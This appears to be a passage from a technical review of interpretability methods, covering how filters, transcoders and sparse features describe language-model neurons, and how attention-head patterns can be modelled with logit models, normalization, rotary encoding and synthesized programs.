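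Separate models for the two signs are a reasonable default if the inputs are words or named properties, because each filter is then easy to interpret. But they are not always enough. For example, activations of the OLMo neuron for "again" are positive when the two weighted sums are both positive and also when they are both negative, and the two cases have different patterns. To check whether separate models are enough, a researcher can fit the single filter, the two rectified filters and the gated form to the same text and compare R² on held-out documents. The simplest form that predicts about as well as the others is the one to report.

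Describing only strong activations could reduce the task further. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each token raised the loss by 2.9%. If the average loss is 2, perplexity rises by about 6%. That is more than the increase Balogh found from making any one block of GPT-2 Large linear, but this change affected every layer at once.

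Tigges and colleagues did not modify one network that processes every token, and they report sparsity only for this one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay active on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so the number needed per token was about twenty times as high. Individual neurons may therefore be easier to describe in larger models, but explaining any one prediction may require more descriptions.

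Fitting only the strong activations would discard the passages that show what suppresses a neuron. Squared error already gives large activations the most influence on the fit, so a researcher can keep the weak ones and report separately how well the encoding model predicts each tail of the activation distribution.

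## Sparse features

A standard sparse feature has the activation max(0, e·x + b), where x is the residual stream and the encoder vector e and offset b are known. We still need to explain which words or earlier features raise or lower e·x.

### A feature's input as a weighted sum

Because the stream is a running sum, e·x splits into one term for each earlier contribution. Suppose sparse features describe the outputs of the earlier feed-forward blocks, so that feature i adds its activation aᵢ(t) times a fixed decoder vector dᵢ. Ignoring rescaling, the sum for a later feature at position t is

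e·x(t) = e·x₀(t) + Σᵢ aᵢ(t) (e·dᵢ) + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(t, j) (e·Oₕ Vₕ xₕ(j)) + e·ε(t)

Here x₀(t) is the starting vector. The double sum covers the earlier attention heads h and the positions j they read, and xₕ(j) is the stream head h reads. The last term, ε(t), is the part of the feed-forward outputs that the features do not reproduce.

The weight e·dᵢ and the matrices Oₕ and Vₕ are fixed once training ends. The sign of e·dᵢ shows whether feature i directly raises or lowers the sum. The activations, the attention weights Aₕ(t, j), the error and the factor by which the model rescales the stream all vary with the text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for one text. With the error included, each feature's sum is then exactly linear in the activations of earlier features.

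The table shows an invented feature for academic citations, with an offset of −1 and three upstream features.

| Upstream feature | Fixed weight | Activation in a paper | Contribution | Activation in a cookbook | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Year | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Recipe | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| Sum | | | 2.2 | | 0.6 |

The citation feature has an activation of 1.2 in the paper and 0 in the cookbook. The negative weight on the recipe feature explains the difference, and a researcher can find that weight without running the model on a cookbook.

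Many of these weights, however, have no practical effect. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so the closest match to a given encoder among 24,576 random features would have a similarity of about 0.15 by chance. Ameisen and colleagues find that this kind of interference often makes the fixed weights harder to interpret than the contributions on a single text. Multiplying each weight by the upstream feature's average activation on text where the later feature is active would remove pairs that never occur together, but it would also remove suppressive inputs, because they are rarely active on that text. Averaging instead over text where the main positive inputs are active avoids this problem.

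### Transcoders

The formula counts only direct contributions from features. To follow a feature's effects through a later feed-forward block, a researcher also needs a description of that block.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the block with a transcoder, a wider layer of sparse features that predicts the block's output from its input:

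zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

block output ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + c

Training minimises the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty proportional to Σᵢ zᵢ, which keeps most features inactive on any given token. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs its own input. Each transcoder feature is an LN unit, so the transcoder is a cascade with a linear last stage. Its filters eᵢ are the same for every text, and the fixed weight between features in two transcoders is again the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector and the earlier feature's decoder vector.

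Multiplying a transcoder feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings gives the feature's direct weights on tokens, as it does for autoencoder features. For one feature in GPT-2's first layer, the largest weights were on "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly Polish surname endings. Dunefsky and colleagues used such weights to identify a feature in a later layer without seeing the text that activated it. Its inputs included features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activated it most confirmed this.

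*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a blind comparison on Pythia-410M in which 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features were interpretable. It also studies how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in one block recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that result took many more neurons. Using more features did not always help, since adding the 24th made performance drop sharply.

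Some blocks have a large linear part, which sparse features reproduce inefficiently. A skip transcoder adds a linear map alongside the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) finds that skip transcoders give a better trade-off between interpretability and added loss than sparse autoencoders.

Another approach keeps the autoencoders and fits linear connections between their features. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* places one autoencoder before a block of Pythia-70M and another after it, then uses gradient descent to find a few weights from the first autoencoder's features to the second's. A large fraction of the later features were approximately linear in the earlier ones, even though the block between them is nonlinear.

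### Why a local gradient is not a global filter

Researchers can also trace a feature through the original block by linearizing it, which means replacing the block with its gradient at one input. For a plain block with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the gradient at input x is

J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes at x. For rectified neurons, the slope is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The best linear map for Gaussian inputs has the same form but uses each neuron's average slope over all inputs. A later feature with encoder e therefore has the local filter J(x)ᵀe on the block's input, and this filter changes whenever a neuron switches on or off.

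Suppose the input has one value p for Polish surnames and another value q for English ones, and two neurons in the block contribute

max(0, p − 1) + max(0, q − 1)

to the later feature's sum. At (2, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), which gives no weight to English surnames. At (0, 2) it is (0, 1), and at (0, 0) it is zero. The usual attribution multiplies each input by its gradient, so at (2, 0) it credits Polish surnames with 2, although the actual contribution is only 1 because of the neuron's threshold.

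Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they prefer transcoders. A gradient on a text with a Polish surname can't show whether an English surname would also activate the later feature, or whether a Polish surname always does. Averaging gradients over many texts gives a general description but no longer explains any single text. A transcoder could represent the two kinds of surname as two features with fixed filters, so that only their activations would depend on the text.

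### How faithful the replacements are

A transcoder's filters describe the transcoder, and they describe the language model only if both compute the outputs in the same way. Matching outputs are weak evidence that they do.

Even the evidence on outputs varies widely. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. When their largest transcoder replaced every feed-forward block of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Their test left out every token that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence, and those are the easiest to get right, so the result is not comparable with the 98.7% agreement that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

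*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can match a block's outputs while computing them differently. The block computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two rectified neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same neurons. But when the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that recognised this input as a whole. Such a feature reduces the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. Its filter has positive weights on all three inputs, which wrongly suggests that the block combines them. Penalizing differences between the gradients of the transcoder and the block mostly solved the problem in this example.

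Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step of the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* builds a two-layer network that first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs on all 16 possible inputs using eight first-layer features as a lookup table and no second-layer features. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but came about equally from all layers with a separate transcoder for each layer. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2, so this is only indirect evidence of the same error.

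Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides the most direct test on real language models. They searched 13 transcoders for "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single neuron. For a gated neuron, they compared encoders with the sum and difference of its two weight vectors, which are the two directions that the second-order average recovers. Neuron features made up over half of feature activations in late layers.

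They then compared the gradients of transcoders and the original blocks, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. When they trained a second transcoder from a different random start, only about 22,000 of the first one's million features had a close match in it, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

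A transcoder that scores 0.3 may still be good. Olah expects even a good one to score below 1, because a neuron that helps represent several features adds terms to the gradient that are irrelevant to the active feature. This doesn't easily explain the large gap between neuron features and the rest, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in arithmetic lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least some of these features have a strong causal effect.

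Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons and applied a trained linear map to their combined output. This preserved the model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the block's output less accurately. Transcoders find some specific concepts that single neurons miss. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. But such a feature may describe the text well without corresponding to a step in the model's computation. A researcher can trust a transcoder filter more if it matches a neuron or reappears after retraining. Otherwise, the researcher should check it by intervening on the original model.

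### Rules for features on attention outputs

These methods take the attention weights as given. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues split a feature's sum by head and source position in this way. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) also describes how earlier features determine where a head attends.

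They trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head in the smallest GPT-2. An existing autoencoder with 24,576 features described the heads' inputs. For an output feature with encoder u, they calculated two scores from the weights:

value score of k = u·(V dₖ)

attention score of q and k = (Q d_q)·(K dₖ)

The key feature k is active at an earlier or the current position, and the query feature q is active at the current one. The value score measures how much k raises the output feature if the head attends to it, and the attention score measures how strongly q draws attention to k. They distinguish three types of rule:

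- A **skip-gram rule** applies when both scores are positive. One feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An **absence rule** applies when a distractor key attracts attention but doesn't support the output feature. Another feature is active at "com" after "://", but "twitter" in the text suppresses it.
- A **counting rule** depends on how often a word has occurred, or whether it has occurred more often than another. One feature tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

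There are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. To narrow these down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first method multiplies each pair's value score by its attention score. The second multiplies the attention score by a variable set to 1 and measures how much the output feature's activation changes with that variable, averaged over training examples.

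The paper tests the skip-gram rules on 100 random features per head. A list of rules predicts that a feature is active if any pair on the list is present. For each feature, the main text describes 100 examples with the highest activations and 100 inactive ones, split equally between training and evaluation. The appendix gives 150 of each, split into training, validation and test sets. Both versions leave 50 active and 50 inactive examples for the final test.

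Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict, and F1 combines the two. Longer lists of rules gave a better approximation. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight-based one, but its precision was lower. Features in higher layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

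The test is lenient. The active examples are the strongest ones, and random inactive examples rarely resemble them, so the test seldom penalizes rules that are too broad. Balanced classes also make precision higher than it would be on ordinary text. If a list predicted no activations, its precision counted as 1, which favours short lists.

The paper gives several figures for how common absence rules are, for different sets of features. According to the abstract, over a quarter of all features in the first layer have one, while according to the introduction, over a third of skip-gram features do. Both can be true if some features aren't skip-gram features. The results section reports a distractor for most skip-gram features, without limiting this to the first layer, and the share increases in higher layers.

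These figures all describe possible suppression. An output feature counts if any of the 24,576 input features has a negative value score and attracts more attention than the output feature's main key. With so many candidates, some would probably qualify by chance. In actual text, 5–25% of the examples that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also inserted the distracting word one to four times at the start of the text. Activation fell further with each copy, which is good evidence that the effect is causal.

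### Which rules fit a single filter

Most of the suppression in an absence rule can come from lost attention, even though the rule looks like a negative weight. The value score of "twitter" in the example is only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". Suppose adding "twitter" cuts the attention on "://" from 0.8 to 0.3, and "twitter" receives 0.6. The contribution of "://" then falls by 0.060, while the negative value of "twitter" subtracts only another 0.004.

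Even so, one filter can predict whether such a feature is active, at least for a single head in the first layer and a fixed current token and position. Each earlier word j then has a fixed attention factor wⱼ and a fixed value vⱼ, and the head divides by the sum of the factors. If the feature has a threshold θ, it is active when

Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ > θ

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

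Σⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ − θ) > 0

This is a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose "://" has a factor of 1 and a value of 1, "twitter" has a factor of 3 and a value of 0, and all the other words together have a factor of 1 and a value of 0. With θ = 0.3, the filter's weights are 0.7 for "://", −0.9 for "twitter" and −0.3 for the rest, so "twitter" gets a large negative weight although its value is zero. The sum is 0.4 without "twitter" and −0.5 with it.

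An LN model cannot reproduce the size of the activation, however. With n copies of "://" and m of "twitter", the head's output is n/(n + 3m + 1). This is 0.5 when (n, m) is (1, 0) or (4, 1), so an LN model would need a weight on "twitter" of −3 times the weight on "://". But the output is also the same, at 0.67, for (2, 0) and (8, 1), which requires a weight on "twitter" of −6 times the weight on "://". No single filter meets both conditions, whatever its nonlinearity, so the encoding model has to include the division.

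| Rule, for one current token | Predicting whether the feature is active | Predicting how active it is |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Positive weight | One filter, if no other word competes |
| Absence | Negative weight | Needs normalization |
| Counting one word | Positive weight and a threshold | One filter with a curve that levels off |
| Comparing two words' counts | Weights of opposite sign | Needs normalization |

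A single filter can fail to capture a list of skip-gram rules with different current tokens, even without competition for attention. Suppose a feature is active for "If … then" and "vehicle … cruise", but not for "If … cruise" or "vehicle … then". The summed weights for each of the first two pairs must exceed the threshold, so the four weights add up to more than twice the threshold. The other two pairs use the same four weights, so at least one of their sums must exceed the threshold too. The researcher needs a separate filter for each current token or a cascade with several filters.

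### Finding inputs that suppress a feature

The top examples for the URL feature don't show the effect of "twitter", just as those for the "blue" neuron didn't show the effect of music. Kissane and colleagues found a similar case in a feature that predicts "board" when the current token came before "board" earlier in the text. They searched a million tokens for this pattern and found 68 places where it was present but the feature was inactive. In many of them, the text contained a stronger reason to predict another word.

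Descriptions that leave out what suppresses a feature may perform poorly when their predictions replace the feature's activations. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* used written explanations to predict the feature activations of a sparse feed-forward block. Replacing the real activations with these predictions raised the model's loss about as much as setting the block's output to zero. Missing suppression is only one possible reason for this result, and the paper concludes that explanations need more detail.

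Fitting a signed filter to ordinary text may not reveal a suppressor. Suppose the URL pattern and "twitter" each occur in 1% of passages, and both occur in 0.1%. The feature's activation is 1 when the pattern occurs without "twitter", and 0 otherwise. The response-weighted average for "twitter" is negative, but its magnitude is 99 times smaller than the pattern's. Least squares gives weights of 0.91 for the pattern and −0.09 for "twitter", although "twitter" completely suppresses the feature whenever the pattern is present. If the researcher fits only passages that contain the pattern, the weight on "twitter" is −1. Adding the product of the two inputs to the full regression also reveals the suppression.

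Fitting the sum e·x + b instead of the activation also helps with sparse features. The activation is zero in every passage where the feature is off, but the sum keeps falling as suppression gets stronger.

With thousands of upstream features, the researcher also has to choose which ones to include. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) predicted brain responses to 200 sentences from a language model's sparse features. They selected features with a penalty on absolute weights, then refitted the selected ones with ridge regression. On average, 18 features per voxel from one type of autoencoder predicted the responses about as well as the full residual stream. The same procedure would suit predicting a later feature in a language model, but individual weights could be unstable. Lubana and colleagues show that an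 autoencoder with too few active features can represent nearly identical residual stream vectors with different sets of features, so the weight for one concept may be split among several inputs.

Spike-triggered covariance can find suppression that the spike-triggered average misses. If a feature is active only when the residual stream is near its mean along some direction, and large deviations on either side suppress it, that direction has a negative eigenvalue. Upstream sparse features are never negative, so one that is usually off can suppress only by switching on, which a signed filter can detect. A negative eigenvalue may also reflect correlations in the text, because word counts and sparse activations are far from Gaussian. Inserting the suspected suppressor into passages that normally activate the feature, as Friedman and colleagues did, tests the effect directly.

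## Attention heads

Describing an attention head means predicting both its attention pattern, which consists of the weights A(t, j), and its output vector h(t). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) treats the two as separable operations. The matrices Q and K determine which positions the head reads, while V and O determine what it takes from them and adds to the residual stream.

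A model can predict a head's attention pattern well and still predict its output badly. If the model misses 5% of the attention, and that 5% falls on a position with an unusually long value vector, the predicted output can be badly wrong. Conversely, if a model of a first-layer head puts attention on the wrong occurrence of a repeated word, the predicted output hardly changes, because the head takes nearly the same vector from both occurrences.

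### Attention as a choice between positions

Suppose the current token and its position are fixed. In the first layer, this also fixes the query Q x(t). The score of an earlier position is then a weighted sum of what that position holds, k·x(j), with the filter k = KᵀQ x(t)/√d. The softmax turns the scores into weights:

A(t, j) = exp(k·x(j)) / Σᵢ exp(k·x(i))

This is a multinomial logistic model. Economists call the same formula conditional logit and use it to model how people choose one item from a set. In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021), each item has a utility that is linear in its features, and the choice probabilities are a softmax of the utilities. For an attention head, the items are token positions.

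A researcher can fit the filter by maximizing

L = Σₜ Σⱼ A(t, j) ln Â(t, j)

where A is the recorded pattern and Â is the model's prediction. This function is concave in k, so any local maximum is global, as in Paninski's generalized linear models. An economist sees only which item a person chose, but here the researcher can record every probability. The logarithm of the ratio of two weights is exactly linear in the inputs:

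ln [A(t, i) / A(t, j)] = k·(x(i) − x(j))

Ordinary least squares on these log ratios recovers k whenever the inputs vary in every direction. As with neurons, the fit is mainly useful when the inputs are words or named properties. L is then the better criterion, because log ratios make an error on a weight of 0.0001 count as much as one on a weight of 0.5.

The equation also shows that a property shared by every position has no effect on the attention pattern. For example, if a whole passage is in French, any weight on "French" cancels out.

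The ratio of two attention weights does not depend on the contents of other positions. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) discusses this property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as a flaw in models of human choice. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, the logit model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 when the alternative is "cat", but only 1/3 when "feline" is added. An attention head does behave this way, because a duplicate of a word reduces the attention on everything else.

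This gives a simple test of whether a filter over words can describe a head. The researcher replaces one earlier word and checks whether the ratio of the attention weights at two other positions changes. In the first layer of GPT-2, the ratio cannot change. In a later layer, a change means that earlier layers have carried information from the replaced word into one of those two positions or into the query, so a fixed weight for each word is not enough.

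### When the query varies

If the current token can vary too, the score is

score(t, j) = x(t)ᵀ M x(j), with M = QᵀK/√d

The attention score multiplies every input at the current position by every input at the earlier one. The query can influence the attention pattern only through these products. If the score were a sum, a(current word) + b(earlier word), the first term would be the same for every earlier position and would cancel in the softmax, so the head would have the same pattern whatever the current word was. One filter over the text therefore cannot describe a head in general.

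In the smallest GPT-2, M has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, although the matrices Q and K that produce it have only 98,304 in total. The likelihood is still concave in M. It is not jointly concave in Q and K, but a researcher can alternate between them, holding one fixed while fitting the other.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make these products interpretable by writing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of sparse features. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each attention score in Friedman and colleagues' rules is a single term of such a sum.

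In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has read about "Aunt Sally" and completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads responsible seem to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two products of query and key features contributed independently. One paired "Mary" in the query with "token after 'Mary'" in the key, and the other paired the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. The cross terms were weak. A single product of one query filter and one key filter would therefore miss part of the pattern.

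Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the attention scores but not the attention weights, which also depend on the scores at all other positions. Their method lists negative contributions at those positions, but someone still has to look for the important ones by hand.

### The softmax as gain control

*Density Modeling of Images using a Generalized Normalization Transformation* (2015) gives a common formula for gain control in sensory neurons, where xᵢ is a cell's response before the division:

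yᵢ = γ xᵢ^α / (β^α + Σⱼ xⱼ^α)

*Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes softmax attention as a special case in which an exponential replaces the power. Softmax also has no constant like β in its denominator, so the weights always add up to 1 and a head must always attend to something.

Suppose one token has a score of 2 and 9 others score 0. Its attention weight is e²/(e² + 9) = 0.45. If 99 others score 0 instead, its weight falls to 0.07, and it would need a score of about 4.4 to get back to 0.45. An LN model fitted to short passages would therefore predict far too much attention in long ones.

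A token that always attracts attention can serve as the missing constant. If the first token of the text has a score of 4, the token with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.10 among 9 others and 0.05 among 99. These weights differ by a factor of about two instead of more than six.

A linear filter can work when the denominator hardly varies, as in GPT-2's broad first-layer heads. Besides a broad preference over positions, Gibson requires a weak dependence on the words. If the words are independent, the denominator's standard deviation, relative to its mean, is

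r · √(Σⱼ p(j)²)

where p(j) is the head's preference for position j regardless of the word, scaled to add up to 1, and r is the relative standard deviation of the factor by which a word changes its weight.

| Preference over positions | Scores vary by 0.5 between words | Scores vary by 2 between words |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 500 positions | 2% | 33% |
| Even over 2 positions | 38% | 518% |

The table assumes normally distributed scores with the given standard deviation. Only the first case clearly justifies a fixed denominator. A broad head that responds strongly to particular words fails the test. The percentages would be higher in real text, where related words occur together.

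For the other heads, the researcher can keep the division, as with absence rules. If the current token and position are fixed, a first-layer head's output along any chosen direction then requires two filters over the words, one for the numerator and one for the denominator.

### Rotary position encoding

Word and position are roughly separable in GPT-2, but most newer models use rotary position encoding. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

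Rotary encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a key that lies Δ positions back, pair c contributes

μ_q μ_k cos(φ_k − φ_q − Δθ_c)

to the score, apart from the division by √d. Here μ_q and μ_k are the lengths of the two arrows, φ_q and φ_k are their angles before the rotation, and θ_c is the pair's fixed rotation per position. The word at the earlier position sets both μ_k and φ_k. It therefore determines how strongly the pair responds and also the distance at which the response peaks.

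Suppose a pair rotates by 22.5 degrees per position, with arrows of length 1 and a query angle of 0. A word with a key angle of 0 contributes 1 at distance 0 and nothing at distance 4. A word with a key angle of 90 degrees contributes 1 at distance 4 and nothing at distance 0. A model that combines a single strength for each word with a distance profile shared by all words cannot reproduce these contributions.

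The problem is smaller for pairs that rotate slowly. In a common setting, with 128-entry keys and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns about 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. A head that relies on slow pairs behaves almost as if it had no position encoding. Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the score then splits into two sums, only one of which depends on position.

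The conditional logistic model can still represent a rotary head exactly, because for a fixed query the score is linear in the products of x(j) with the sine and cosine of Δθ_c, and the frequencies are known. With 64 pairs, however, using these products as inputs multiplies the number of weights by 128.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the mixing also makes learning harder. They trained small transformers to find, for example, the character three places to the left of "z" in a string. Average accuracy was 11% with rotary encoding and rose to 95% when they changed the encoding so that the word sets only the lengths of the arrows. The difference was much smaller on ordinary web text, where a model with 774 million parameters had a perplexity of 15.85 with rotary encoding and 15.45 with the alternative. The mixing thus hinders someone describing a head more than it hinders the model's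 predictions.

### Programs that reproduce attention patterns

A program can express rules that no weighted sum can, such as "attend to the subject of the current verb". Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write a Python program for every head in four models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the head's attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.
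2. Give a summary of the strongest weights to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and ask for a function that computes the pattern from the text alone. The function may use standard tools for parsing grammar.
3. Show the language model the program's best and worst predictions and ask for one revision.
4. Test every head against the whole library of programs and keep the one that fits it best.

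They score a program by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where the sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions, and a program puts everything on the first. The minima add up to 0.6 and the maxima to 1.4, so the IoU is 0.43. Because the weights for each current position add up to 1, the share of attention in the wrong place is (1 − IoU)/(1 + IoU), which is 40% here.

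The paper gives two sets of average scores. The last two columns come from its appendix, which does not cover Llama-3B.

| Model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for that head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | – | – |

By these figures, the best programs misplace between 12% and 24% of the attention. The fourth model, BERT, had much lower scores. Its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones, which may make their patterns more complex.

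For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own. The success therefore comes more from searching a large library of programs than from the language model's reading of a particular head's examples.

Many of the easy heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. Programs that predict this pattern dominate GPT-2's early layers, while programs based on grammar are more common in the middle layers. A high score means little for such a head. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, a program that puts all of it there has an IoU of 0.82 but doesn't predict where the other 10% goes. That 10% may matter most, because it is the only part that depends on the text's content. Removing the first position and rescaling the remaining weights before scoring would show whether a program captures it.

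Hayes and colleagues also ran the models with programs in place of the real patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average. In one of two controls, programs of the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once they replaced 5–10% of the heads. This control is easy to beat, because a wrong program feeds misleading information to later layers.

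Deleting the heads is a stricter control because it did less damage. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Hayes and colleagues conclude that most of the first heads in the order contribute little to the model.

The same caution applies to their results on six question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy hardly fell when programs replaced 30–40% of the heads, but deleting heads instead gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

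### Predicting heads from other heads

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear models that predict a head's query, key or value vectors from the corresponding vectors of a few other heads at the same token. The main analysis covers Llama-3.1 8B, Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B, using about 30,000 tokens of web text for each. For every target head, it ranks the other heads in the same and earlier layers by how well each alone predicts the target, then regresses the target on the best few together.

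For the keys of Llama-3.1 8B, three reference heads gave a mean R² of 0.71 and five gave 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, R² often exceeded 0.85. Before training, the average R² from a single head was below 0.05, which is about what random keys would give. If the residual stream varies equally in all directions, a random 128-dimensional key subspace contains on average 128/4,096, or 3%, of the variance of another random key. The predictability therefore comes from training. In OLMo-2, the key matrices within a layer shared more directions as training went on, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal.

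These scores measure redundancy and are weak evidence of what any head computes. Heads in one layer all read the same residual stream, so their keys can predict each other, just as the responses of two unconnected cells can when the cells share an input. Suppose the stream has a topic entry with variance 9, constant within each passage, and a word entry with variance 1. Head A's key is the topic entry, and head B's key is the sum of both entries. A's key predicts B's with an R² of 0.9. But for a constant query, the topic adds the same amount to every attention score in a passage and cancels in the softmax, so head A attends equally to all positions, while B attends according to the word. Two heads with identical keys can also attend to different places if their queries differ.

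The paper uses the redundancy to save memory, by storing only some heads' keys and values and reconstructing the rest. Reconstructing half of the heads lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. On mathematics tasks in Llama, reconstructing only keys lowered scores by 2.0 points, and reconstructing only values lowered them by 4.3. The part that the regression misses thus affects the models' behaviour, especially for values.

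### Low-rank descriptions of the query-key matrix

The matrix M contains everything about how a head scores pairs of stream vectors, apart from rotary encoding. A singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of separate products:

score(t, j) = Σₙ σₙ (uₙ·x(t)) (vₙ·x(j))

Each term applies one filter to the current position and another to the earlier one, then multiplies the results. If a single term dominates, the filter on the earlier positions always lies along v₁, and the query sets only its strength and sign. If three terms matter, the filter for any query is a mixture of three fixed vectors. The number of important terms is therefore the number of key filters to interpret, regardless of vocabulary size.

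*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when these vectors correspond to features of the text. It proves that if a head learns to attend only when one feature is present in the query and another in the key, M has a single term. The term's filters are the two features' directions multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, the same correction that whitening applies to a spike-triggered average. Suppose the stream has only two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The filter for the first is proportional to (1, −0.75). It doesn't point in the first feature's direction, but its dot product with the second is zero, so it detects the first feature without interference from the second.

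In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, they examined heads that help complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They decomposed relative attention, a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. This measure accounts for the competition between positions, which Kamath and colleagues' scores leave out. One to four of a head's 64 terms were typically enough to reach the total. These terms often had some of the smallest singular values σₙ, so keeping only the largest would have missed them. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed the sparsity.

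The count somewhat understates how many terms matter. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum equals or exceeds the relative attention, so it can omit negative terms. If the terms are 5, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 4 and the count is 1, although the other three terms are far from negligible. The test also covers only heads with a known role in one task.

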